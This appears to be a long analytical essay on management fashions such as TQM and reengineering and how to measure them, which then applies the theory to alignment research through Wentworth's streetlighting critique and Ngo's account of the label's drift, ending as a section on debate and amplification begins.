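Zbaracki (1998), in *The rhetoric and reality of total quality management*, used interviews, documents and observation to study how the programmes developed in five organizations. There were 9 to 16 interviews at each organization, according to AcaWiki's entry on the paper.

Zbaracki distinguished the technical version of TQM, with its statistical tools, from the version that people talked about. Managers first heard about TQM through success stories from elsewhere. Their own organizations then tried parts of it, but people who found the statistics intimidating or didn't know what TQM involved held back the technical work. Managers kept what seemed to suit them and reported their own successes, which other managers then heard. Talking About Organizations' *Rhetoric vs. Reality*, a podcast episode on the study, stresses that the pursuit of legitimacy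 drove many of these decisions and that looking good could hurt the organization's actual performance.

This cycle would make published accounts of TQM too favourable even if no consultant exaggerated, because failures drop out at each stage. Five organizations can illustrate the process but are too few to show how common it is. Easton and Jarrell's screening found that 70 of 193 apparent adopters had no serious programme, which gives a rough idea of the scale.

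Talk and practice also differed within individual companies. *Why Total Quality Management Programs Do Not Persist* (2003) attributes the failure of many top-down programmes to the gap between what senior managers said they intended and what happened in each part of the organization, a gap that varied with how well each part was run. A company-wide measure, such as a yes-or-no record of implementation, does not show these differences.

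Even firms with outstanding quality teams seem to have preferred the easier parts of TQM. Rosett and Rosett studied companies whose teams were winners or finalists in a national quality competition, drawn from more than 2,200 nominations. Joint problem-solving was about twice as common as giving workers authority to make decisions. They attribute this to the extra monitoring and company-wide change that handing over authority requires. If Powell was right that empowerment brought much of TQM's advantage, many firms adopted the easier but less valuable practices.

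### Consultants in the boom and after

David and Strang found that generalist consultants dominated the TQM boom and that quality specialists dominated the years after it. If the market had rewarded technical competence all along, specialists should have been prominent from the beginning. *TQM Fades PDQ*, a news item in Governing about their study, blamed short-lived fads on consultants without any particular expertise, whom it called "fashion surfers". David and Strang also proposed that a fashionable practice can return to its technical roots once the excitement is over, and that this helps the practice last.

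Jung and Lee studied how management consultants responded when reengineering arrived. From a directory of American consultants, they identified 478 firms that offered TQM services at some point between 1992 and 2004 and did not yet offer reengineering. They recorded 174 cases of one of these firms adding it. They then examined what predicted these additions and whether the predictors changed after 1999, by which time reengineering's popularity had begun to drop sharply.

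Up to 1999, a consultancy's contacts were the best predictor of whether it would adopt reengineering. Jung and Lee measured how many of its fellow members in professional associations sold each technique. An increase of one standard deviation in contact with sellers of reengineering was associated with a rate of adoption about 37% higher, and the same increase in contact with sellers of TQM with a rate about 38% lower. The firm's own expertise made no significant difference. After 1999, expertise predicted adoption and contact with sellers was no longer significant. Firms with more information-technology services, which reengineering relied on, were more likely to add it, and firms with more personnel services, which fitted TQM, were much less likely to.

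Jung and Lee concluded that consultants imitated other firms in the boom and considered their own abilities in the bust. The evidence is stronger for the second part than for the first. The coefficient for contact with reengineering firms fell only from 1.06 to 0.85. It lost significance mainly because 51 firms added reengineering after 1999, against 123 before, which makes the later estimate much less precise. The shift towards skills is larger than chance would easily produce, but the directory reorganized its categories in 1999, the year at which Jung and Lee split their data. The number of information-technology categories rose from nine to 19, so part of the apparent shift may come from the same firm receiving a different score before and after.

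Consultants were less likely to start offering reengineering if many others in their city already sold it, presumably because the local market was crowded. So although they imitated other consultants in some ways, as Strang and colleagues assume in their model, they also avoided competition as ordinary businesses do.

Jung and Lee did not measure whether TQM or reengineering worked for clients. But their findings show that sellers can start or stop offering a technique for reasons not directly related to clients' results, such as whom they meet at association meetings.

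### The order of events

Careful studies of how TQM affected profits came too late to explain either its boom or its decline. Hendricks and Singhal published in 1997 and Easton and Jarrell in 1998, when applications for the Baldrige award had been falling for at least six years. Managers who adopted TQM around 1990 relied on the example of Japan, the reputation of the award winners and what other firms told them. The best evidence in its favour appeared after business journalists had lost interest, and it did not revive the fashion.

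Bad news fits the timing better, since complaints that TQM cost more than it returned appeared around 1992, when business coverage peaked. Managers may have been learning from disappointing programmes, which the studies of hospitals and nominal adopters suggest were common. If so, popularity did follow results, but they were the results of the average firm that tried TQM with modest effort. Serious adopters did well at the same time, so the decline is poor evidence of what TQM could achieve when a company carried it out thoroughly.

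Reputation could also explain the boom. If the business world admires a company for its association with a popular technique, whatever its profits, its managers have a motive to adopt the technique and little motive to check whether it works. But reputation does not easily explain the decline, because award applications had been falling since 1991 even though TQM was still associated with higher standing in 1995. Either companies did not know about this benefit, or they cared more about something else, such as the cost of the programme or the appeal of reengineering.

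Companies chose whether to adopt TQM, so these comparisons all depend on how well the researchers allowed for differences between firms that adopted it and firms that did not. The causes of its decline are even less certain, because the studies of performance followed companies that adopted TQM and not those that gave it up. Results would explain much of the decline if the firms that gained least were the first to drop it. If firms that were gaining from TQM dropped it just as early, the cause would have to be promoters, imitation or the search for something newer, though some of those firms may have dropped only the name and kept the practices.

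## How to tell a fashion from an idea that failed or was absorbed

Article counts for quality circles and total quality management both rose and then fell, but several processes can produce that curve. Abrahamson acknowledged this in a footnote to his definition of fashion, mentioning rules that regulators withdraw and problems that go away when conditions change.

An organisation may drop a technique that worked well because the problem it addressed has gone away. An airline that starts a fuel-saving programme when oil prices double has good reason to drop it when they fall back, even if it saved as much as expected. A technique can also remove the problem itself, as when a factory has so few defects left that weekly meetings about them are no longer worth the time. In other cases, users find that a technique does not work, or its useful parts become routine. The difference matters because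 the airline should revive its programme if oil prices rise again, but nobody should revive a technique that failed.

Some definitions make it harder to tell a fashion from an idea that failed. Phillips Carson, Lanier and colleagues (1999), in *A historical perspective on fad adoption and abandonment*, proposed that a fad stops being a fad once it has proved effective in many settings. Successful fads then no longer count as fads, so the rest will look ineffective however managers chose them. Abrahamson's definition avoids this problem because it allows a fashionable technique to be excellent. But it requires evidence that promoters caused the swing in popularity, which a count of articles can't supply.

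### What article counts leave out

Madsen and Stenheim (2013) explain in *Doing research on 'management fashions'* that most early studies of management fashion relied on print-media indicators because databases are cheap to search and cover many countries. Researchers can also read the articles to see whether the writers favour a technique, and whether they are consultants, academics or journalists. Madsen and Stenheim cite Benders, Nijholt and Heusinkveld (2007), *Using Print Media Indicators in Management Fashion Research*, for both the method's practical advantages and its limits.

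The main limit of these counts is that they measure how much is written about an idea, not how much it is used. In *The fashion of management fashion*, Clark (2004) objected to the assumption that organizations adopt and reject ideas as the volume of writing about them rises and falls. He compared it to studying the clothes advertised in *Vogue* to learn what the average person wears. He also cited the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, who measured dresses in fashion magazines from 1844 to 1914 and conceded that ordinary clothes lagged behind the pictures.

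*Management knowledge in the mirror* reports that Swan, replying to Clark, thought he relied on the same simple view of how knowledge develops that he criticized in others. The essay adds that Clark himself cited the growing number of papers and special issues to show that research on management fashion had become popular. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because writing papers is most of what researchers do, so a count of papers measures activity in a research field much more closely than activity in a factory.

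The choice of search term can cause a different kind of error. A search for "total quality management" finds almost nothing before the late 1980s, although the older label "total quality control" meant much the same thing. Counting only the newer label would therefore make an idea that had mostly just been renamed look new, and a later renaming would make it look abandoned. Spell found that some fashions appear in specialist fields before they spread through management publications generally, so a search limited to general management journals would date them too late.

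The choice of database also affects how quickly a fashion appears to fade. *Popular concepts and the business management press* linked the differences it found between types of publication partly to how each type works. A weekly business magazine needs a new subject sooner than a scholarly journal does, so a database that gradually adds scholarly journals will make later fashions look slower to fade, even if managers lose interest as quickly as before.

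### When a field grows faster than a label

The number of papers that use a label also depends on how much the field publishes. If a label appears in 100 of a field's 1,000 papers one year and in 150 of its 4,000 papers some years later, its count has risen by half but its share has fallen from 10% to 3.75%.

The number of papers that mention the idea has grown, but their share of the field's papers has collapsed. The count better shows whether people gave up on the idea, and here they didn't. The share better shows whether the field's attention moved elsewhere. Madsen and Stenheim quote Jung and Kieser's definition of fashions as concepts that quickly gain "large shares in the public management discourse". By that definition the label has gone out of fashion, although interest in it grew.

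The source of the 3,000 extra papers also matters. If newcomers wrote them all on another subject, the original researchers are still publishing 1,000 papers a year, and the label's share of their work has risen from 10% to 15%. If the database added existing journals, the field may not have grown, and some of the 50 extra mentions may come from them. Researchers can check for changes in the database by following a fixed set of journals. They can also count authors as well as papers, in case a few people are writing more.

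Google's Ngram Viewer charts how often phrases appear in digitized books as shares instead of counts, so growth in the number of books published doesn't inflate the results. But books take longer to write than articles, so it will date a short fashion late. *The possibilities and limitations of using Google Books Ngram Viewer* (Madsen and Slåtten, 2022) assesses the tool.

Growth in a field's output also makes a label appear to peak later. Suppose a label's share of papers follows a normal bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, while the field's output grows by 10% a year. The number of papers using the label will peak about ten months after the share does, because for a while the field grows faster than the share falls. The curve's width does not change. The delay matters when judging whether interest fell before or after a piece of bad news.

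### Are fashions getting shorter?

Carson, Lanier and colleagues (2000), in *Clearing a path through the management fashion jungle*, rated 16 fashions from five decades on eight criteria, including how radical each was, how broadly it applied and how much fear it induced. They then related the ratings to the fashions' life cycles and economic conditions. They found that recent fashions were broader but shorter-lived.

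Fashions could be getting shorter because promoters are competing harder for novelty, or because firms find out sooner what a technique is worth. A broader technique may also disappoint sooner because firms try it in more unsuitable places. Comparing recent fashions with older ones is difficult too, because a fashion that began in 1990 could be at most ten years old when the article appeared in 2000, whereas one from the 1950s could have lasted forty. Any recent fashion whose whole life a researcher could observe by then had to be short. Steady growth in publishing is less likely to distort the comparison, since it shifts a bell curve without narrowing it.

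The internet has since changed both the fashions and the evidence about them. In 2015, *Social media and management fashions* noted that researchers had not yet considered whether social media changed the market for management ideas. A 2020 review by Abrahamson and Piazza set out to check how well the older theories had held up, and included newer practices such as agile management and HR analytics.

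A count of printed articles now misses much of the discussion. If articles about a technique fall from 200 to 100 a year while online posts about it rise from 50 to 400, the print count shows a decline even though total discussion grew. Adding the posts can also mislead, since one enthusiast can write hundreds of them. Online discussion may shorten fashions by spreading bad news faster, or lengthen them by letting small groups of users stay in touch after magazines stop covering the technique. Finding out which would require measures that are comparable before and after the internet, and print counts are not.

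### Asking managers what they use

Surveys get closer to use. The consulting firm Bain has asked managers since 1993 which of about 25 management tools they use and how satisfied they are with them. Bain's *Management Tools & Trends*, which covers 1,268 managers surveyed in 2017, shows large falls from earlier highs:

| Tool | Highest reported use | Use in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission and vision statements | 88% (1993) | 32% |
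| Strategic planning | 88% (2006) | 48% |
| Total quality management | 73% (1995) | 34% |
| Scenario and contingency planning | 70% | 19% |
| Strategic alliances | 69% | 25% |

These figures need a correction for general trends, just as article counts do. Managers reported using an average of 16.1 tools in 2002 and 7.5 in 2017. Strategic planning fell from 88% use in 2006 to 48% in 2017, when it was still the most widely used tool. That is a drop of 45% in a period when the average number of tools fell by about half, so strategic planning held up slightly better than the typical tool, although its decline would look like the end of a fashion on its own.

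The survey also shows that many firms kept using total quality management after press coverage declined and rivals declared it finished thirty years ago. Business coverage peaked in 1992, but 73% of managers still reported using it in 1995. Bain's *Management Tools & Trends 2023* (2023), based on more than 1,000 responses from December 2022, put its use at about 36%, half the 1993 level of 72%. That is close to the 2017 figure, so its use seems to have stopped falling.

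Average satisfaction among users has also risen, from 3.78 in 1993 to 4.29. Bain suggests that managers have learned to ignore hype and choose the tools that suit them. But the average would also rise if dissatisfied users had left. If the half who stayed had always rated it 4.29 and the half who left had rated it 3.27, the average would have risen by the same amount without anyone changing their opinion. Bain calls each survey a snapshot, and the mix of countries also affects the average, since Asian managers tend to report higher satisfaction. If dissatisfied users did leave, though, that would mean results had influenced the decline.

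Dissatisfaction explains why some management tools decline, but not all. Bain generally finds that managers make more use of the tools they like. Its clearest example of a tool that declined because it disappointed managers is knowledge management, which aims to help a company generate and use information. By 2006, 69% of managers used it, but satisfaction was low, and Bain eventually removed it from the survey. Mission statements declined even though Bain thought their ratings in 2017 were high enough to justify wide use. Only 28% of managers reported using them in the 2023 edition of the survey.

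Managers' survey answers also have weaknesses. Madsen and Stenheim point out that surveys usually treat adoption as yes or no, so two firms that do quite different things under one label count as the same. Respondents may also flatter their firms. In the 2023 edition, 83% of corporate leaders agreed that almost everyone in their company was fully engaged and proud to work there, but Gallup had found that only 21% of employees worldwide were engaged. Bain also sells management advice, so it stands to gain from the idea that tools work when managers choose them well. Direct observation of work would avoid most of these problems, but it is slow, and Madsen and Stenheim found that few researchers had used it.

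### The hype cycle

Since 1995, Gartner, a technology research firm, has published a popular account of these rises and falls called the hype cycle, which plots expectations over time. An innovation attracts attention, and expectations climb to an inflated peak, then fall into a trough as people are disappointed. People then learn what the innovation is good for, and expectations recover to a lower, steadier level that Gartner calls the plateau of productivity. Clark, drawing on earlier work by Gill and Whittle, describes five stages of a management fashion: invention, dissemination, acceptance, disenchantment and decline. Both accounts include a peak followed by disappointment, but Gartner's ends in recovery, while Clark's ends in abandonment.

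Tests of the hype cycle have found little support for it. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own technology reports and found inconsistencies. They concluded that peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, though not necessarily with this model. Michael Mullany, a technology investor, reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 onwards in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). He found that few technologies had moved along the curve as Gartner drew it, and many appeared on the charts only once or twice.

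Total quality management resembles the hype cycle's plateau, with steady use and satisfied users. Knowledge management does not, because it disappeared from the survey. Bain notes that newer approaches to the same problem have since appeared, some of them based on artificial intelligence. Counting these as a recovery would leave the hype cycle predicting nothing, because no technique could fail to recover if any later attempt at the same problem counted. The hype cycle would also predict nothing if a technique still in the trough could always be said to need more time.

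### Five observations

Article counts and surveys of use cannot show why a technique declined. The table lists five other observations that can help, and shows what each would look like if users had learned that the technique failed, if they had absorbed it into ordinary work, or if attention had merely moved to something newer.

| Observation | The idea failed | Firms absorbed it | Attention moved on |
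|---|---|---|---|
| Does decline follow published negative findings? | Yes | Not usually | No |
| What do critics cite? | Measured results | There are few critics | Its age, or the new alternative |
| Who leaves first? | Specialists leave early too | Generalists | Generalists |
| Does the content survive under another name? | Little of it | Yes | Often, as a new product |
| Did anyone show that the successor was better? | Often | There may be no successor | No |

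Published negative findings are evidence that a technique failed only if they came before its decline and are rarer among techniques that keep growing. If most techniques attract a critical study within five years, many declines will follow one by coincidence. Managers whose own quality programme had lost money also did not need to wait for a published study. The lack of an earlier published finding is therefore weak evidence that a technique declined because its novelty wore off, especially where users can judge results for themselves.

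Finding out what critics cite requires reading their articles. Abrahamson and Fairchild found that writing about quality circles became more reasoned as the fashion declined, but reasoned writing doesn't always report results. It also helps to check when the evidence became available. If critics in 1985 relied on studies from 1979, the evidence had not changed, and the question is why writers ignored it during the boom.

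When generalists abandon a technique before specialists do, it suggests that some people were following demand more than the subject. Specialists usually know more about the results, so if they also leave early, the technique is more likely to have failed. It is less informative when specialists stay, because they may have built their careers on a technique that failed. Researchers should classify people by what they worked on before the boom, since a generalist who has sold a technique for five years may look like a specialist. Comparing whole communities is too coarse to distinguish fashion from failure. *The diffusion of management fads* found that academic and practitioner journals took up and dropped most of the eight techniques it studied together, which would happen if both followed fashion or if both followed the same evidence.

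When a practice survives under a new name, the label and the practice need separate explanations. A consultancy might rename its quality meetings and sell them again with no new evidence, so that the label changed for the sake of novelty while the practice continued. The description used to identify the practice should date from before the name change, since a later one may have been broadened to fit whatever survived.

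The strongest evidence that a change was not mere fashion is a demonstration, made before attention shifted, that the new technique does the same task better than the old one. If the new technique solves a different problem, neither may be better, as with the airline's change after oil prices fell. When advocates of reengineering declared total quality management finished, a manager choosing between the two needed to know which would improve a firm like hers more. She could not have learned this from the main studies of total quality management and profits, because they compared firms that used it with other firms and did not test it against reengineering.

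## Whether research fields follow fashions, and the dispute about alignment

Researchers have to test ideas and publish their evidence, which seems to protect them against fashion better than managers are protected. But they also need publications, grants and the good opinion of colleagues who cannot check every claim, so they have reasons to work on whatever others are working on. Several management scholars have therefore looked for fashions in academic research, including their own.

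### Concepts in organization studies

In *Fashion in organization theory*, Bort and Kieser (2011) analysed how theoretical concepts spread through organization research. A concept might spread because well-known authors use it, leading journals publish it or it comes with a ready-made method. These factors would point to fashion only if they helped a concept spread regardless of how much it explained, since well-known authors may have better ideas and leading journals may choose better articles.

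*Reducing Uncertainty in Scholarly Publishing* (Bort and Schiller-Merkens, 2011) measured how much the journal and the method matter by tracing 39 concepts through 2,033 articles in 39 journals from 1960 to 2008. The concepts include "bounded rationality", the limits on people's ability to work out the best decision, and "transaction cost", the cost of making and enforcing a deal. Journals demand originality, but reviewers also favour work that fits what they already know. Bort and Schiller-Merkens argued that concepts help scholars meet both demands, because applying a familiar concept to a new subject is much easier than inventing a theory.

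The share of the journals' articles that used one of the 39 concepts rose from 0.97% in 1967 to 7.72% in 2006, so the growth was not just a result of journals publishing more. Bort and Schiller-Merkens estimated how quickly one article on a concept led to the next. The rate was about 28% higher after an article with quantitative data than after a purely theoretical one, while qualitative articles made no clear difference. Publication in a more prestigious journal also raised the rate. For concepts introduced in theoretical articles, the rate was about 22% lower, although Bort and Schiller-Merkens had expected these concepts to spread faster because such articles give readers more to think about.

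Scholars under pressure to publish have a reason to prefer a concept that comes with a method they can copy, regardless of how much it explains. But a concept that people can measure is also easier to test, so good scientific judgement would lead to the same preference.

Eleven of the concepts first appeared in these journals in the early 1970s and six in the early 1980s, and the number of new concepts fell steadily after that. Older concepts were also more likely than newer ones to be taken up again. Bort and Schiller-Merkens concluded that scholars reuse existing concepts at the expense of new ones, even though they claim to prize originality. This differs from Abrahamson's account of management fashion, in which promoters clear old concepts away.

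Part of this result comes from how the concepts were chosen. Each concept had to belong to a theory that appeared in handbooks published between 1996 and 2006, which excludes theories that were once popular but had vanished by then. Other researchers also had to take the concept up at least twice within ten years, so the newest ones had less time to qualify. The sample therefore favours concepts that lasted, and is better evidence that some concepts last a long time than that most do.

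Bort and Schiller-Merkens's explanation still matters for alignment. Organization studies has several competing ideas of what good research is, and they argued that scholars who are unsure which will count follow the dominant one. In their account, weak shared standards lead to conformity and a preference for measurable work rather than a rush of new ideas.

### Information systems and machine learning

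Baskerville and Myers (2009), in *Fashion waves in information systems research and practice*, applied Abrahamson's theory to a technical field, the study of how organizations use computer systems. Using bibliographic data, they found that both researchers and practitioners had short-lived bursts of interest in particular topics, and that research closely paralleled practice. Like Abrahamson, they wanted academics to play a more active part in setting fashions.

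Technology changes quickly in this field, so interest in a topic may fall because firms have replaced the system it concerned. When research parallels practice, it is unclear whether academics are copying managers' enthusiasms or studying what firms do.

Machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI systems, is closer still to alignment research. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticizes habits of writing in that field, including "mathiness", the use of mathematics to impress or obscure rather than clarify, and the misuse of language, such as technical terms with suggestive everyday meanings. It suggests possible causes, including a fast-growing community, too few experienced reviewers, and incentives to seek attention and business opportunities. These conditions would help fashions form, but the article does not measure how quickly topics replace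 one another.

### Wentworth's charge that alignment rewards easy problems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) criticized his own field in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a widely read post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. He claimed that most alignment researchers choose easy problems over problems likely to decide whether humanity survives. He called this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

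His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who join a fellowship or win a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate and soon has small, tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him.

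Suppose that 100 newcomers divide equally between a hard problem and an easy one. Each year, 80% of those on the easy problem have enough results to continue, compared with 20% of those on the hard one. After one year, 40 people remain on the easy problem and 10 on the hard one. After two years, 32 and two remain, so the easy problem's share has risen from 50% to 94%, even though nobody has copied anyone else or changed their mind about which problem matters more.

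The selection process Wentworth describes has little to do with novelty. Management fashions end because promoters, competitors or disappointed users turn to something else, whereas this process would keep a productive but unimportant line of work going for as long as it produced results. It would also produce the same numbers if the easy problems were the right ones to work on, which Wentworth acknowledges is possible.

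Wentworth added a psychological explanation. A newcomer sees the hard part of a problem, doesn't know where to start, and turns to something easier. She may then tell herself that the easier version is still useful progress, or that future AI systems will solve the rest. But Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider whether the work is useful, because the people around her treat it as useful. This is the kind of imitation described in the bandwagon models.

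The argument's weakness is that it assumes its main premise. Wentworth says that showing alignment researchers are mostly streetlighting would take hundreds of pages, and links to earlier criticisms instead. He also says that someone avoiding a hard problem will always find a rationalization. If so, a researcher's good reasons for her choice would look the same as bad ones, and nothing she said could count against the theory.

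Wentworth proposes recruiting people about as able as a physicist with a doctorate, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the current field. He blames the present mix of researchers on recruitment through university clubs of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. One reviewer of his post said he was wrong about the technical background of scholars at MATS, one of the fellowships he mentions. The reviewer attributed most of the post to a difference in taste between someone who likes approaches from physics and the average alignment researcher.

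### Ngo's charge that the label lost its meaning

Richard Ngo, who worked at the AI laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that "alignment research" came to cover so much that it no longer differs clearly from research that makes AI systems more capable. He traces this to a habit of justifying projects by their expected effects. Since the future could go many ways, a researcher can nearly always describe a scenario in which a given project helps.

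One of Ngo's examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let language models browse the internet. He remembers hearing that it was alignment work because models that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined it. By his account, it was also the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Another example is Anthropic's first paper, which presented building a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo objects that this meant inventing a more capable product to have something to align.

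He says that the same thing happened to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Its advocates had justified it as a first step towards better ways of supervising AI systems, but in his view "this next thing never came". Instead, Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI systems.

This account resembles the history of the label "reengineering", which also came to mean very little. Ngo still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important, but he wants to stop using "alignment research" as a rallying cry. He thinks "AI safety" is an even worse term.

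The comparison with management fashions is limited because the term "alignment" has been stretched without losing its followers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 on non-technical work, up from 100. These figures come from one analyst and cover more than alignment, but they do not suggest a decline.

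Ngo is also a participant with strong views. Much of his history rests on his own memories, and he repeatedly describes his claims as his sense or understanding of events. He includes himself in the criticism, saying that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. His evidence is good on how people inside the laboratories talked about their work but weaker on why they did it. He admits that he can't tell which of the Anthropic paper's authors sincerely believed its justification.

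### New directions and new terms

The criticism of alignment closest to the charge of management fashion is that the field gives more attention to new ideas than to careful tests of existing ones. Alignment researchers have made this argument themselves. Forum posts don't have to meet a machine-learning conference's standards of evidence, the field is growing quickly, and there are few agreed measures of progress. Under these conditions, the argument goes, a researcher can gain status by announcing a new direction, coining a memorable term, using impressive mathematics or pleasing established insiders.

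This argument is plausible, and many alignment researchers would accept its description of the field's standards. Its conclusion about novelty is less certain, because organization studies also lacks agreed standards, yet its scholars seem to have reused old concepts. Researchers who are unsure how others will judge them may stick to an approach that insiders already respect.

Cleo Nardo, a forum contributor, has suggested that alignment is now moving this way. Nardo's impression was that new AI safety terms for threats, techniques or research agendas, good or bad, used to appear quite often but had not done so for the previous six to twelve months. Nardo asked whether others thought this was fair. If it is right, it counts against the idea that alignment depends on a steady supply of new labels. Nardo was unsure how worrying it was, but it would worry someone who thinks the field has settled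 on the wrong problems.

A dated glossary would test the impression by recording when each term first appeared, how many people other than its inventor used it, and when they stopped. If fashion drives the field, new terms should replace old ones at a fairly steady pace, whereas under Wentworth's selection fewer new terms should appear and those attached to productive work should last a long time.

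### Where the theory of management fashion fits

Neither Wentworth nor Ngo builds on the theory of management fashion, but the roles that Abrahamson described have rough counterparts in alignment research.

| In management | In alignment research | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants and gurus supply techniques | Senior researchers propose frameworks | They usually work on the frameworks themselves |
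| The business press spreads them | Forums, papers and fellowships spread them | Most readers are researchers and can answer back |
| Managers adopt them | Newcomers and laboratories adopt them | Newcomers receive money for adopting |
| Shareholders expect modern management | Funders expect results, and the public expects safe products | Few outsiders can judge the work |

The theory fits best where a laboratory chooses a safety strategy. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI first but also needs a strategy for safety, either as cover or because he is worried. He consults two experts. One thinks that alignment is very hard and that racing makes it impossible. The other's views leave some room for racing, so the company adopts a simplified version of them. Such a company looks responsible to people who cannot easily check, which is the benefit Abrahamson thought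 managers got from fashionable techniques. Wentworth's story is hypothetical, though, and the choice would look the same if the second expert was right.

Newcomers face something like the norm of progress. Someone on a grant of a few months has to show results before the money runs out, and a small experiment within an established programme is more likely to produce them than a year of thinking about a hard problem. This pressure favours visible output, whether or not it is new.

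A manager pays a consultant for a technique, and the consultant earns more by selling the next one. In alignment, by contrast, funders and laboratories pay researchers to work on a framework. A few large funders could therefore move the field by changing their minds, and a chart of papers might show a rise and fall caused by a budget decision. Researchers would have to compare grants with publications to distinguish a change in funding from a shift in the field's beliefs.

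Senior researchers also lack the consultant's main reason to keep fashions short, which is the need for a new product every few years to stay in business. They gain when a framework that carries their name lasts, and have little to gain by declaring it out of date. Someone who wants to displace an established framework or stand apart from other researchers does have a motive to declare it out of date, but doesn't depend on a regular supply of new products.

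Results are also hard to judge, which should encourage imitation, as ambiguity does in the bandwagon models. Researchers can observe whether a method makes an existing model follow instructions better, but not yet whether it controls an AI system much more capable than people. Other people's choices should therefore influence them more on claims about future systems than on claims about present ones.

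The field's small size makes any count unreliable. There were roughly 300 technical researchers in 2022, so a single training programme could have shifted a tenth of the field by moving 30 people to a new framework. The field's growth can also mislead. A framework with 60 people in both 2022 and 2025 would have fallen from 20% of technical researchers to 10% because the field doubled.

These criticisms also differ in tone from those of quality circles. Abrahamson and Fairchild found that writing about quality circles was emotional as the fashion rose and more reasoned as it fell. Wentworth apologizes in advance for being unkind and declines to argue his premise, while Ngo writes of his horror at his own earlier deference to OpenAI. Two posts are a small sample, and both writers care about the stakes, but neither post reads like a sober reassessment of one failed technique.

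### The case that turnover is ordinary research

A research framework is often a bet, and researchers expect most bets to fail. If ten teams each try a different idea for a year and only one idea works, a good field drops the other nine, and a chart of the ten labels would show nine short-lived bursts of interest.

Wentworth's own example supports this defence. He thinks Alice was right to stop working on eliciting latent knowledge once she saw she was making no progress. If many people did the same, interest in the problem would fall for a good reason, probably without any published result. He complains about what replaced the work, and about the lack of people able to make progress on it.

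The defence is stronger if researchers say beforehand what would make them give up. Otherwise they can always describe a failed framework as a useful first step, or one they dropped out of boredom as a failed bet. Ngo wants people to state the beliefs their decisions depend on and to acknowledge when events disprove them. That would also help later readers distinguish a failed bet from a change of taste.

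Changing technology gives researchers another good reason to drop an idea, just as falling oil prices give an airline a good reason to end a fuel-saving programme. Ngo recalls that in 2018 and 2019 the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about general-purpose AI mostly expected it to need some kind of body. He and two colleagues on the safety team trained characters in game-like worlds to follow spoken-style instructions. Once large language models could hold a conversation, researchers could study instructions more directly. An idea suited to agents in simulated worlds might lose attention for that reason, and not because it was wrong or had gone out of fashion.

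Anthropic's first paper made this argument in general terms. According to the passage that Ngo quotes, earlier alignment work was mostly narrow or speculative, and the excuse had been that no highly capable, general-purpose systems were available to study. Once large language models existed, researchers could work on the problem itself. Most other reasons for changing approach are matters of judgement, but the arrival of usable systems can be dated.

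Ngo replies that the change came from within the field. Researchers who described their work as alignment helped build the larger models, then cited those models as the reason for working differently. This weakens the excuse as a defence of the laboratories' behaviour. It doesn't make the old questions more useful, because a researcher who had no part in building the new systems still has to decide what to study now that they exist.

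New names also have ordinary uses. In a general defence of jargon, the forum contributor niplav argued that most sciences, engineering disciplines and subcultures invent words to communicate more efficiently. Some of this may be an attempt to keep outsiders out, but niplav thought the habit too universal to be worthless. Alignment researchers work in universities, companies and small non-profit groups, or alone, and a name such as "debate" lets them find one another's results and argue about the same proposal. This works only if everyone uses the name for roughly the same thing, and Ngo complains that this is no longer true of the field's broadest label.

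The slow arrival of new terms that Nardo described suggests that many researchers stay with existing agendas. An obvious reason is that newcomers need supervisors, who already have agendas, so a growing field may add people much faster than ideas. Others expect growth to bring more variety, because more people will try more things. If researchers do mostly stay, the charge that they chase novelty is wrong, though they may still be imitating others.

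Critics and defenders disagree most sharply about easy problems. The reviewer who attributed Wentworth's complaint to taste wrote that much of what he calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", meaning that researchers are right to prefer problems they can make progress on. Suppose one problem is ten times as important as another, but a year's work has a 1% chance of progress on it and a 30% chance on the less important one. The expected value is 0.1 for the important problem and 0.3 for the easier one, so the easier one is the better choice. If the hard problem is a hundred times as important, its expected value is 1.0 and it becomes the better choice. Wentworth believes that solving the easy problems does little or nothing to solve the ones that matter, which would put their importance close to zero. Nobody can reliably measure these numbers, so people who reason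 equally well can continue to disagree.

The same reviewer cited a comment by the researcher Leo Gao that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, while a few people do good work anyway. Evidence of bad incentives in alignment would therefore not show that it is more prone to fashion than chemistry or economics. That would require comparing the fields using the same measure of how long ideas last and what ends them.

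Another reviewer admired Wentworth's description of streetlighting and his criticism of recruitment, but doubted that alignment should aim only at solving one large problem. The reviewer thought researchers with good judgement can also do great work by following their curiosity towards a deeper scientific understanding. By that standard, a framework that never became a working safety method could still have been worth pursuing if researchers learned something from it about how AI systems behave.

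## Three alignment research programmes traced from launch to 2026

A single named framework is easier to check than a whole field because its papers, criticisms and name changes can be dated. Three alignment programmes have records long enough for the five observations. They are a group of 2018 proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors; eliciting latent knowledge, a problem posed in 2021; and sparse autoencoders, a method for reading what goes on inside a neural network.

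Since 2023 a small team of reviewers has also published a yearly survey of alignment research agendas. The three editions are *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. They help to date the changes of name and to compare the three programmes with the rest of the field.

### Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling

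Reinforcement learning from human feedback works less well when people can't tell good answers from bad ones, for example because a model has written a program too long for anyone to read. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for this problem, all of which use AI systems to help people judge the work of AI systems.

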